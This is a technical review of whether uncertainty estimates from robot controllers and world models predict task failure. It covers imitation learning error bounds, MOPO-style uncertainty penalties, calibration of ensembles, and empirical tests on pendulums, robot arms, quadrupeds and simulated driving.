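| Thin coverage goes with high uncertainty | Models that fit the data equally well differ where data are missing | All the networks extrapolate to a heavy pole in the same way |
| High uncertainty goes with wrong predictions | The error that the models share is larger where they disagree more | The networks disagree, but their mean torque is right |
| Wrong predictions accumulate | Later steps do not correct earlier errors | The controller observes a small error and corrects it at the next step |
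| Accumulated error makes the task fail | The task tolerates little deviation | The pole reaches the top by a different path |

Sparse data produce both high uncertainty and wrong predictions, so uncertainty can forecast failure without causing it. The uncertainty score is informative only to the extent that it is high when predictions are wrong. Uncertainty may correlate only weakly with the task's outcome even if each step between them is fairly strongly correlated with the next. In a simple linear model where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the first and last is the product of the correlations between neighbours. Four correlations of 0.8 give 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

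### When does disagreement mean error?

Suppose the networks in an ensemble return torques *a*₁ to *a*ₘ with mean *ā*, and the demonstrator would have applied *z*. Then

average of (*a*ᵢ − *z*)² = (*ā* − *z*)² + variance of the *a*ᵢ

The left side is the average squared error of the networks. The right side is the squared error of their mean, which they all share, plus their disagreement. The average squared error therefore can't be smaller than the disagreement. The five torques of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 from the heavy-pole example have a variance of 0.18, so their average squared error is at least 0.18 whatever the right torque is.

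Low disagreement doesn't prove that the robot will act correctly. On the familiar pole, the torques ran from 0.9 to 1.1 with a variance of only 0.004. If the right torque there were 1.5, the shared squared error would be 0.25, about sixty times the variance. High disagreement doesn't prove that the robot will act wrongly either, because the controller applies the mean, and a mean of 1.0 may be right. The second link holds only if the shared error grows with the disagreement, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

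More data may not remove the shared error. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert perfectly, for example because a human demonstrator sees things that the robot's sensors miss, or because their bodies differ. As demonstrations accumulate, networks of the same design can converge on the same imperfect policy, so their disagreement shrinks even though the error remains.

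*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that networks trained by the same random procedure disagree, on average, as often as they are wrong if they satisfy a condition called class-aggregated calibration. The result applies to learners that choose among discrete actions. The condition is that whenever a share *q* of the networks chooses an action, that action is correct in a fraction *q* of such cases, counted over all actions together. Let *p*ₖ be the share of networks that choose action *k* in a given situation, and let *Y* be the correct action. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², and one network picked at random is wrong with probability 1 − *p*_Y. Under the condition, the average of *p*_Y equals the average of Σ*p*ₖ², so the two probabilities are equal on average.

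For example, suppose that in a set of situations, 90% of the networks choose "left" and 10% choose "right". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If "left" is correct in 90% of these situations and "right" in the other 10%, a random network is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. If "left" is always wrong, the probability of error rises to 0.9, but the probability of disagreement is still 0.18.

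The equality between disagreement and error relies on the ensemble being calibrated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, which is when someone would most want to rely on the equality. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which disagreement was meant to avoid. And because the equality is between averages over a set of situations, even a calibrated ensemble gives no guarantee about the robot's current situation.

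### From wrong actions to a failed task

The standard result on how errors accumulate in imitation learning comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

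*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

Until its first error, the learner follows the expert's path. The probability that the first error comes at step *t* is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. After that error, the learner may be in states that no demonstration contains, where the training error implies nothing about its behaviour. The bound therefore uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which totals at most *T*. Summing εₜ × *T* over all steps gives *T*²ε.

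With an error rate ε of 1% and T = 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. The total cost of 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is vacuous. If we instead assume that any error is fatal and that errors are independent, the learner succeeds with probability exactly (1 − ε)ᵀ.

| Error rate per step (ε) | Most extra cost over 100 steps (*T*²ε) | Success rate if any error is fatal |
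|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 100 (vacuous) | 37% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 (vacuous) | 0.003% |

A tenfold rise in the error rate ε barely changes the success rate at the top of the table but changes it greatly in the middle. Even an uncertainty score that tracked ε perfectly would therefore need a different cut-off for each task length. At ε = 0.001, for instance, the success rate falls from 90% over 100 steps to 37% over 1,000.

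The success rate also depends on whether errors at different steps are independent. Suppose the controller errs at every step with the heaviest 1% of poles and never errs with the rest. The average error rate is again 0.01, but 99% of the rollouts succeed. This is the best case for an uncertainty score, because the failures are concentrated in a few contexts that the score might identify. If errors occurred at random with the same probability in every rollout, no score could rank the rollouts in advance.

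Quadratic growth is a worst case, but it can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The example's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps at ε = 0.01, compared with 1 if mistakes had no effect on later predictions.

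They also give a smaller bound of *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover at a cost of 5, the extra cost at ε = 0.01 would be at most 5 instead of 100. In this bound, though, ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, therefore runs the learner, has the expert label the states it reaches, and retrains on all the labels collected so far.

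This difference between the two bounds is a reason to expect run-time uncertainty to be useful. Training error is measured only on the expert's states, while an uncertainty score is computed on the states the robot actually reaches, including those it reaches after a mistake. But the score does not measure *u*. For example, the same wrong torque may add one extra swing early in the pendulum's rollout but drop the pole when it is near the top.

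A further problem is that torques are continuous. A torque of 0.5001 differs from the expert's 0.5, so almost every action counts as an error and ε is close to 1. Success depends more on whether small deviations grow. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation in the pole's state by a factor *k* and adds an error of 0.001. The deviation levels off at 0.01 if *k* = 0.9, but reaches 2.6 after 100 steps if *k* = 1.05.

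*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such exponential growth can occur even if the robot's dynamics are stable both when it runs freely and when the expert controls it. Feedback between the dynamics and an imperfect copy of the expert can cause the instability. In the example, *k* depends on how the learned policy reacts to deviations, which can't be inferred from the spread of its torques in a single state. The paper also finds that expert data with good coverage prevent this growth, even under unstable dynamics, and gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid it.

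*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as more benign when actions are discrete. It cites *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which shows that changing the training loss can remove the harmful dependence on task length. That analysis assumes the learner can represent the expert's policy. The strength of the third link therefore varies with the type of action, the training method and the data, even when the uncertainty scores are identical.

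### From a wrong model to a disappointing return

When a controller uses a dynamics model, errors come from wrong predictions of what the world will do. *Uncertainty Averse Pushing with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Arruda, Mathew and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that pushes a box to a goal. Its planner adds the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step, so it tends to choose pushes with predictable results. In simulation, the planner found paths around the uncertain regions. On the real robot, these pushes were sometimes hard to reproduce, and the main hardware tests left uncertainty out of the cost.

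Avoiding uncertain predictions matters more when an optimiser searches through the model, because the search tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Researchers call this *exploiting* the model. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will, on average, look about 3.2 better than it is. Exploitation is most dangerous in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot test a promising plan before training ends.

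Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) worked out in *MOPO* when an uncertainty penalty protects against this. Their method trains a policy inside a learned dynamics model and subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward at every step. It aims to ensure that the penalised return never exceeds the real one.

The return is the sum of rewards, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. Let η be a policy's return in the real world and η̂ its return in the model. Let *V*(*s*) be the real future return from state *s*. For a state *s* and action *a*, define *G*(*s*, *a*) as the average *V* of the next state according to the model minus the average *V* of the real next state. This difference measures how much one wrong prediction overstates the policy's future return.

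The derivation switches from the real world to the model one step at a time:

1. Let *W*ⱼ be the return if the model generates the first *j* steps and the real world generates the rest. Then *W*₀ = η, and as *j* grows, *W*ⱼ approaches η̂.
2. *W*ⱼ₊₁ and *W*ⱼ differ only in where one transition comes from, so *W*ⱼ₊₁ − *W*ⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ E[*G*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ)].
3. Adding up these differences gives η̂ − η = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E[*G*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], where the states are those that the policy visits in the model.
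4. Suppose |*G*| is at most *c* times the model's error *d*(*s*, *a*), and the uncertainty score *u*(*s*, *a*) is at least *d*(*s*, *a*) everywhere. Then, with λ = γ*c*,

η ≥ Σₜ γᵗ E[*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − λ*u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

The right side is the penalised return, so a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return. Yu and colleagues also prove a bound for the policy with the highest penalised return. Its real return falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times that other policy's total discounted uncertainty. It should therefore roughly match the policy that collected the data, since the model is usually accurate where that policy went.

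This argument depends on the condition in step 4, that the score is never smaller than the model's true error. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. Let the error *d* be the largest difference between the model's probability for any event and the true probability. Then *c* = 100 and λ = 99. Suppose the model predicts that one hard push will bring a heavy pole upright, with a reward of 0 for the push and 1 at every later step. In reality the pole falls, and every later reward is 0. The model is right about everything else.

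| Score for the push | Return in the model | Penalty | Penalised return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal to the true error) | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 9.9 | 89.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

The guarantee holds only for the first score. A score that ranked this push as the most uncertain of all, but gave it a value of 0.1, would still give a plan worth nothing a penalised return of 89.1. The guarantee requires scores of the right size, which is a stricter condition than ranking actions well.

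It can also be as loose as the bound for imitation. An error of 0.01 at every step produces a total penalty of 99 × 0.01 × 100 = 99, almost the largest possible return. The factor 1/(1 − γ), here 100, acts as the length of the task and appears twice in the penalty, just as *T* does in *T*²ε.

The practical version of MOPO does not meet the condition. Its score is the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they leave λ for the user to tune.

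Their experiments nevertheless show that a heuristic penalty can help a lot when the task leads away from the data. One simulated robot had to learn to jump using data from learning to run. Its average return was 4,017 with the usual penalty, 3,577 with a penalty based on the networks' disagreement, and −981 with no penalty. A four-legged robot had to run at 30 degrees to the direction in its data, and its returns were 2,531 with the usual penalty, 2,256 with the disagreement penalty, and 19 with none. On one standard running dataset, the penalty made no difference.

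Newer methods still make this assumption in a different form. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) trains on the more pessimistic members of an ensemble instead of subtracting a penalty. Its estimate is a reliable lower bound on the real return if the true dynamics are among the ensemble's models. Lin, Wang and Zheng consider this condition easy to satisfy with good data coverage, accurate training and a large pool of models. It is most doubtful in contexts the data covers poorly, where a forecast of failure would be most useful.

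### Does uncertainty track the model's errors?

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested this link directly. It compared six uncertainty scores on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, a one-legged jumper, using D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Each score comes from an ensemble of dynamics models that predict a mean and a spread for the next state.

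In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained the models on one dataset and measured their errors on datasets that different policies had collected from the same robot. For the second test, on model exploitation, they trained policies inside the models with no uncertainty penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model, then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to see what would really have happened next. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the squared prediction error.

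| Score | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two models' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest spread that any model predicts (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
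| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first four scores rank errors well on data from other policies. The last two rank them poorly even though they use the same ensemble, so the choice of formula matters. The ensemble standard deviation, which combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, is the best or close to the best score throughout.

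Exploitation lowered the score's correlation from 0.82 to 0.61 on HalfCheetah but left it at 0.79 on Hopper. The decline on HalfCheetah suggests that a score validated on recorded data may become less reliable when a policy is optimised against the model. The test may understate this problem because these policies trained without an uncertainty penalty. A policy trained with one gains most from model errors to which the score assigns low uncertainty.

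Lu and colleagues also measured how well the ensemble standard deviation detects the largest 10% of prediction errors and the 10% of imagined states and actions farthest from any training example. The AUROC was 0.90 for the large errors and 0.79 for the distant points. For the most extreme 1%, the values were 0.93 and 0.90. The standard deviation tracks the model's error more closely than it tracks training coverage, and it can be low far from the data.

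When a model generalises correctly to an unfamiliar state, a low uncertainty score avoids a false alarm. But Lu and colleagues mention that the score may also be low because the network gives distant inputs nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones, in which case its confidence would be unjustified.

Their results also complicate the third link. Within an imagined rollout, errors came in spikes rather than simply growing with time, and the model's predictions often became accurate again afterward. Longer rollouts mainly gave more opportunities for a spike. A rollout's average uncertainty could hide a spike, even though one bad prediction at the wrong moment might decide the outcome.

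The size of the scores was much less dependable than their order. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each dataset. With the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the best λ was 4.5 on one Hopper dataset and 37 on another. On a third Hopper dataset, MOPO's original score had given a result of 24, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, and a variant without any penalty had reached 56. The same type of score gave a result of 106 with more models, longer imagined rollouts and a λ of 39. The score evidently contained useful information there, but extracting it required tuning against actual results.

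### A world model for a walking robot

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) extended the approach to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. Their dynamics model uses 32 steps of recent history to predict the robot's velocities, joint positions and joint torques 50 times a second. A recurrent network processes the history and feeds five output networks, and the disagreement between their predictions is the measure of uncertainty. When the model's predictions were fed back in as input, this disagreement rose along with the error.

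The robot's behaviour depended on the weight of the penalty, λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, it stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 worked. Low uncertainty therefore does not guarantee success, because the model can predict a motionless robot very well even though the robot is failing to walk. Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the real robot and ran it on the hardware. This showed that the method can produce a walking policy, but it did not test whether uncertainty predicts which runs will fail.

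*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) independently tested the released model on 20 separate stretches of recorded walking. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Both tend to grow as a prediction runs on, so time alone could produce a high correlation. However, disagreement ranked the errors better than a count of steps did at every horizon from 8 steps upwards.

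The disagreement was far too small. If it were a calibrated standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of the errors would be smaller than it. Only 16% were after one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. A larger λ could correct for a constant factor, but no single λ can correct for one that grows with the horizon.

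Singh traced the shortfall to several causes:

- **Shared parameters.** The five predictors have 89% of their parameters in common, so they can disagree only about what the shared network passes on. In models that Singh trained from scratch, fully separate networks brought the spread closer to the error by a factor of 1.8.
- **A shared path.** At every step, all five receive the average of their predictions as the next input, which prevents their differences from accumulating. When each ran on its own predictions, the share over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.
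- **Errors that no ensemble can show.** If every network of a given design is wrong in the same way, their disagreement misses it. Even separately trained networks had errors larger than their spread implied after a single step.

A separate correction for each horizon brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But only 84% of the errors over 100 steps then fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. Large errors, which are the most likely to make a robot fall, were therefore about three times as common as the corrected score implied.

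Some uses need only the ranking and a threshold. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds on the same kind of world model and ends an imagined rollout once the uncertainty passes a threshold. Under one setting, the threshold was 0.081 for ANYmal D and 0.133 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, so even this simpler use requires a separate threshold for each robot.

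Singh's data cover one robot, one gait and flat ground, and Singh trained no policy on the model. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore evidence that uncertainty tracks prediction error on familiar terrain, but not that prediction error leads to a fall.

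## Does the signal track success for small controllers, in simulation and on physical machines?

The most direct test is to run a controller in several contexts and compare its uncertainty with its results. Thakur and colleagues did this on the physical Furuta pendulum. Other researchers have compared the two in simulated manipulation and driving, and on a real robot arm.

### Scores that cover a whole rollout

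In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, an expert controller, optimised separately for each pole weight, supplied the demonstrations. The Bayesian network learned from demonstrations in a single context, number 6 on their list, and its results in each context come from five independent runs. For each run, they added up the uncertainty σₜ and the reward *r*ₜ over all the steps:

total uncertainty = Σₜ σₜ  total reward = Σₜ *r*ₜ

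Runs with higher total uncertainty had lower total reward. Thakur and colleagues call the relationship strong, but they give no correlation coefficient or AUROC. Only the experts train on the reward, not the network, so a high total reward suggests that the network followed the expert closely.

The plot combines differences between poles with differences between runs on the same pole. Suppose all the light-pole runs have uncertainty near 10 and reward near 90, and all the heavy-pole runs have uncertainty near 30 and reward near 20. The overall correlation would be close to −1 even if uncertainty had no relation to reward among runs with the same pole. That correlation would be enough to decide which poles need more demonstrations, which is what Thakur and colleagues wanted, but not to predict which of five attempts with the same pole will fail.

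Uncertainty summed over the whole rollout also cannot forecast success, because the sum is only known once the rollout ends. In an invented example, two runs last 200 steps each, with an uncertainty of 0.3 per step while the pole is swinging and 0.06 while it is balanced. One run gets the pole upright after 50 steps and keeps it there, so its total is 50 × 0.3 + 150 × 0.06 = 24. The other never gets it upright, so its total is 200 × 0.3 = 60. The totals separate the success from the failure, but the two runs have identical uncertainty for the first 50 steps. Here the failure causes the high total by keeping the pole in states where the network's uncertainty is high.

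The network's input includes recent rewards, which could add to this effect. A failing run produces lower rewards than those in the demonstrations, so the input may become unfamiliar once the run is already going badly.

Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, scored each episode by its peak uncertainty instead of its total. Their policy controls a simulated Fetch robot arm from camera images and learned each task from 4,000 demonstrations. At every frame, the policy computes its action 50 times with dropout switched on. The raw variance of these actions would be misleading, because the gripper slows down near an object and small movements have small variances. Hung and colleagues therefore split each movement into a length and a direction before measuring the spread. They summed the uncertainty over windows of 20 frames (0.8 seconds) and used the highest sum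 as the episode's score.

They ran 800 test episodes and sorted them into ten bins by this score. In both pushing and pick-and-place, the success rate fell as the peak uncertainty rose. They again report no coefficient. In pushing, many of the middle bins had success rates close to the overall average, so the score was of little use for predicting success in a large share of the episodes.

Episode length could explain part of the relation. An episode ends when the task succeeds or after 200 frames, so every failure lasts 200 frames, while a success might take about 100, like the demonstrations. A failure then has about ten separate 20-frame stretches in which the uncertainty can peak, and a success has about five. If the uncertainty were just independent noise in each stretch, the failure would have the higher peak with probability 10/15, so a score with no information about the task would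 have an AUROC of 0.67. Comparing only the first 100 frames of every episode would remove this effect.

Some of the peaks in uncertainty probably came before the failure and others after it. Hung and colleagues often saw high uncertainty when the gripper approached the cube off to one side, while there was still time to correct the movement. They also saw it when the gripper had missed the cube and was already moving up.

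### Evidence from acting on the score

For simulated robots, Thakur and colleagues test whether their rule for requesting demonstrations is useful, rather than plotting uncertainty against reward. The robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, have to run or swim forwards as fast as possible, and the contexts differ in the masses and lengths of body parts such as the torso. Under the rule, the learner requests demonstrations when the average uncertainty over the last *m* steps exceeds *c*Ω, where Ω is the average uncertainty in the contexts where the network has already trained and *c* is a constant the engineer chooses. After a request, the learner retrains on all the demonstrations so far, updates Ω and restarts the episode.

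For example, if Ω is 0.06 and *c* is 1.5, the threshold is 0.09, so an average uncertainty of 0.42 triggers a request for demonstrations. Ω starts at zero, so the learner always requests demonstrations in its first context.

In one test, Thakur and colleagues arranged the contexts so that the first two were similar and the third was different. A naive learner asks in every context, so it spends its first two requests on the similar ones. A learner that follows the rule should skip the second context and ask in the third. After two requests each, the learner with the rule earned more reward across all the contexts than the naive one.

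They then repeated the test with the contexts in five random orders. The learner came close to the naive learner's reward with fewer requests, and did much better than a baseline that made none. Lower values of *c* and *m* led to more requests but little extra reward.

This evidence is indirect because the rule can be useful even if it only detects that a context is new, not whether the controller would fail there. The random-order test also doesn't include a comparison learner that makes the same number of requests in randomly chosen contexts. Since extra requests added little reward, such a learner might have done nearly as well.

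In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of adding to a small set of human driving data in CARLA, a driving simulator. They added either randomly chosen recordings or the same amount of data from the recordings with the highest uncertainty, then tested the resulting policies at intersections. All the training data came from CARLA's Town 1.

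| Training data | Success in Town 1 | Success in Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 41% | 24% |
| Starting set plus random recordings | 52% | 34% |
| Starting set plus the most uncertain recordings | 68% | 51% |
| All the available recordings | 55% | 40% |

Choosing training data by uncertainty clearly beat choosing it at random, and even beat using all the data. Cui and colleagues suggest that mixed driving styles made the full set harder to learn from. Their uncertainty score also tends to be higher in turns, and the test was about intersections, so the selection may have worked partly by adding turns to the training data. A recording can also be useful for training without showing a situation where the policy would have crashed.

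Hung and colleagues used the uncertainty to trigger recovery during the task. When it passed a threshold, the arm backed up to a recent position with low uncertainty and then chose actions that a second network predicted would keep the uncertainty low. They set the threshold using episodes with known outcomes. In 100 pick-and-place episodes, the better version of the policy succeeded 69% of the time without recovery and 82% with it. But moving the arm at random when the uncertainty passed the same threshold gave 74%, and resetting it to a random position gave 76%. In pushing, the rates were 53% without recovery, 62% with it and 60% with random movement, each with a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Every recovery method started when uncertainty was high, and none started at random moments for comparison, so the results cannot show how much the timing contributed.

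### Warnings in the seconds before a crash

A driving simulator records exactly when a car crashes or leaves the road, so researchers can check whether the uncertainty rose beforehand. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, did this with two networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. One outputs a steering angle, and its uncertainty is the variance of 128 dropout samples. The other assigns probabilities to 200 small ranges of angle, which allows other scores, including *mutual information*:

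*I* = *H*(average of the samples' probabilities) − average of *H*(each sample's probabilities)

*H* is the entropy, and the mutual information *I* measures how much the samples disagree, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. *I* is zero if every sample gives "left" and "right" equal probability, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if half the samples are certain of "left" and half of "right".

In the first test, Michelmore and colleagues looked at 200 images with the predicted steering angle drawn on them as a straight line. They marked an angle unsafe if following it for roughly three seconds would take the car off the road. The first network's variance detected unsafe angles with an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the second network's mutual information.

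In the second test, the car drove until it crashed. A threshold on mutual information detected 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, but it also gave false alarms in 28% of normal driving samples. The threshold's usefulness depends on how often crashes happen. If a crash were three seconds away in 1% of all moments, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct.

Cui and colleagues predicted infractions in CARLA, which they defined as collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and driving onto the kerb. Their score, from 20 dropout samples, is

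*U* = (*TD* · *H* · *VR* + *λ* · *SD*)²

*TD* is the change in the distribution of the samples since the previous step, *H* is their entropy, *VR* is the share of samples that differ from the most common output, *SD* is their average distance from that output, and *λ* is a weight. The final score is the steering value plus 0.6 times the throttle value. It predicted infractions better than the spread of either output alone, although Cui and colleagues show this only as curves and do not report the areas under them.

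An alarm counted as correct if an infraction followed within 3, 5 or 10 steps (about 1 to 3 seconds). A longer window makes any score look better, because an infraction is more likely to follow an alarm within it. The test used only routes on which the policy was already known to commit infractions. On safer routes, a larger share of alarms would probably be false.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports the largest of these driving tests, covering 265 occasions on which a simulated car left the track. Some happened in extreme weather or darkness, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks driving. Grewal and colleagues compared dropout with deep ensembles, both trained only on sunny images. They set each alarm threshold from the range of scores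 in normal sunny driving.

They also tested SelfOracle, a detector from Stocco, Weiss and colleagues' *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and does not use the policy's uncertainty. The autoencoder trains on images from normal driving, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

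The table averages the results for alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure. Precision (*P*) is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of failures that had an alarm. The score *F*₃ = 10*PR*/(9*P* + *R*) combines them, with most of the weight on recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | *F*₃ | *F*₃, extreme weather | *F*₃, milder weather | *F*₃, faulty networks |
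|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 samples | 37% | 92% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 87% | 89% | 93% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79% | 96% | 92% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 92% | 76% | 57% |

Dropout detected almost as many failures as the ensembles, but with far more false alarms. Its precision of 37% means about 17 false alarms for every 10 correct ones. *F*₃ partly hides this difference, since a detector with perfect recall scores 71% even if four out of five of its alarms are false.

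The warnings were also less reliable further in advance. The ensemble of 50 detected every failure one second ahead, but only 84% of them three seconds ahead. In milder weather, it detected 70% of failures three seconds ahead.

Two features of the design make these results more favourable than those of a real deployment would be. First, Grewal and colleagues chose the best settings and confidence levels using the same failures that the table reports. Second, they took recorded drives from an existing dataset and trained new networks to score the images, so the uncertainty came from these networks rather than the one that was driving. This probably made the faulty drivers easier to detect, since a car drifting towards the edge of the road produces images that well-trained networks have rarely seen. The results are good evidence for using an ensemble as an independent monitor, but weaker evidence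 that a controller's own uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

### A score taken before the attempt

In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast made before the main task begins. A robot arm has to strike a puck into a target area beyond its reach, so it cannot correct a bad strike. The robot first pokes the puck, usually for about a second, and five networks use the puck's motion to estimate physical properties such as its friction and centre of mass. A separate policy then uses these estimates to choose the strike.

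The uncertainty here is about the puck's properties rather than about an action. Each network outputs an estimate and a spread for every property, so the score includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The robot strikes once the uncertainty about every property is below a threshold.

Aoyama and colleagues tested the score in 100 simulated trials, letting the robot explore for the maximum time and then strike. They used a different physics simulator from the one in training, to imitate the move to a real robot. Uncertainty tended to be lower before successful strikes than before failed ones. The difference was clearest for sliding friction and the sideways position of the centre of mass. They show the two distributions but do not report an AUROC.

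Uncertainty about a property helps to forecast success only if the task depends on that property, which helps to explain why these two properties stood out. In a separate experiment, Aoyama and colleagues gave the striking policy wrong values for one property at a time and measured how quickly the success rate fell. It fell steeply for errors in sliding friction and the sideways centre of mass, and more slowly for errors in static friction, the force that resists the start of a movement.

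In the training simulator, exploration succeeded 92.3% of the time and the striking policy 98.7% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 91.1%, close to the overall success rate of 90.1%. Most failures therefore came from poor estimates rather than from strikes that were too difficult. Uncertainty about the estimates should be most informative when failures have this cause.

Aoyama and colleagues used trials with known outcomes to choose a threshold for each property, so that a set percentage of the successful trials fell below it. This limits how often the robot keeps exploring when it could already succeed, but not how many failures also fall below the threshold.

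The same weakness appeared on a real KUKA robot arm. With three pucks of different friction, the uncertainty about friction fell below the threshold every time, and eight of nine strikes succeeded. The robot also had to push a box of eggs to the edge of a table without letting it fall. All five attempts succeeded with the eggs on the left side of the box, but only three of five succeeded with the eggs on the right, even though the uncertainty there was below the threshold and the estimates of the centre of mass were correct.

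High uncertainty was a better guide. When Aoyama and colleagues moved a puck's centre of mass to one side, the robot's estimates were poor and the trials failed. The uncertainty stayed above the threshold, which prevented a strike, even though the ensemble had never trained on motion like this. The team thinks the cause was that the simulator treats the puck as touching the table at a single point, while a real puck touches it with its whole lower surface.

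### What each test counts as success

These tests use the same two words, "uncertainty" and "success", for quite different measurements.

| Test | Uncertainty about | Period covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Torque | The whole rollout | Total reward |
| Hung and colleagues | Movement of the gripper | The most uncertain 0.8 seconds of an episode | Task completed or not |
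| Michelmore and colleagues | Steering angle | One image, or a moment a few seconds before a crash | Angle that a person marked as unsafe, or a crash |
| Cui and colleagues | Steering and throttle | About 1 to 3 seconds before an infraction | Collision, wrong lane or kerb |
| Grewal and colleagues | Steering angle | 1 to 3 seconds before a failure | Car leaves the track |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Physical properties of an object | The end of exploration, before the strike | Puck reaches the target area |

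Total reward has no natural threshold between success and failure, so an AUROC for the pendulum would depend on the threshold chosen. An unsafe steering angle in one image is not yet a failure, because the network may correct it in response to the next image. The driving tests measure how well uncertainty predicts that something will go wrong in the next few seconds, when the car may already be drifting off course, rather than whether the whole drive will succeed. Only Aoyama and colleagues measure uncertainty before the main task and compare it with the final result.

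### Unfamiliar or difficult?

A heavier pole differs from the one in the demonstrations, but it is also harder to swing up. Doubling the mass doubles the energy needed to raise the pole to the same height, and the motor is no stronger, so even an expert might earn less reward. If uncertainty rises because the pole is unfamiliar and reward falls because it is heavy, the two will correlate even if the network copies the expert equally well in every context.

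Thakur and colleagues had an expert for each pole, so they could have compared the learner's reward with the expert's instead of using the raw reward. For example, an expert might earn 100 with a light pole and 60 with a heavy one, while the learner earns 95 and 55. The learner's reward is 40 lower with the heavy pole, but it is 5 below the expert's with either pole. High uncertainty about the heavy pole would then predict low reward without indicating that the network had copied the expert badly.

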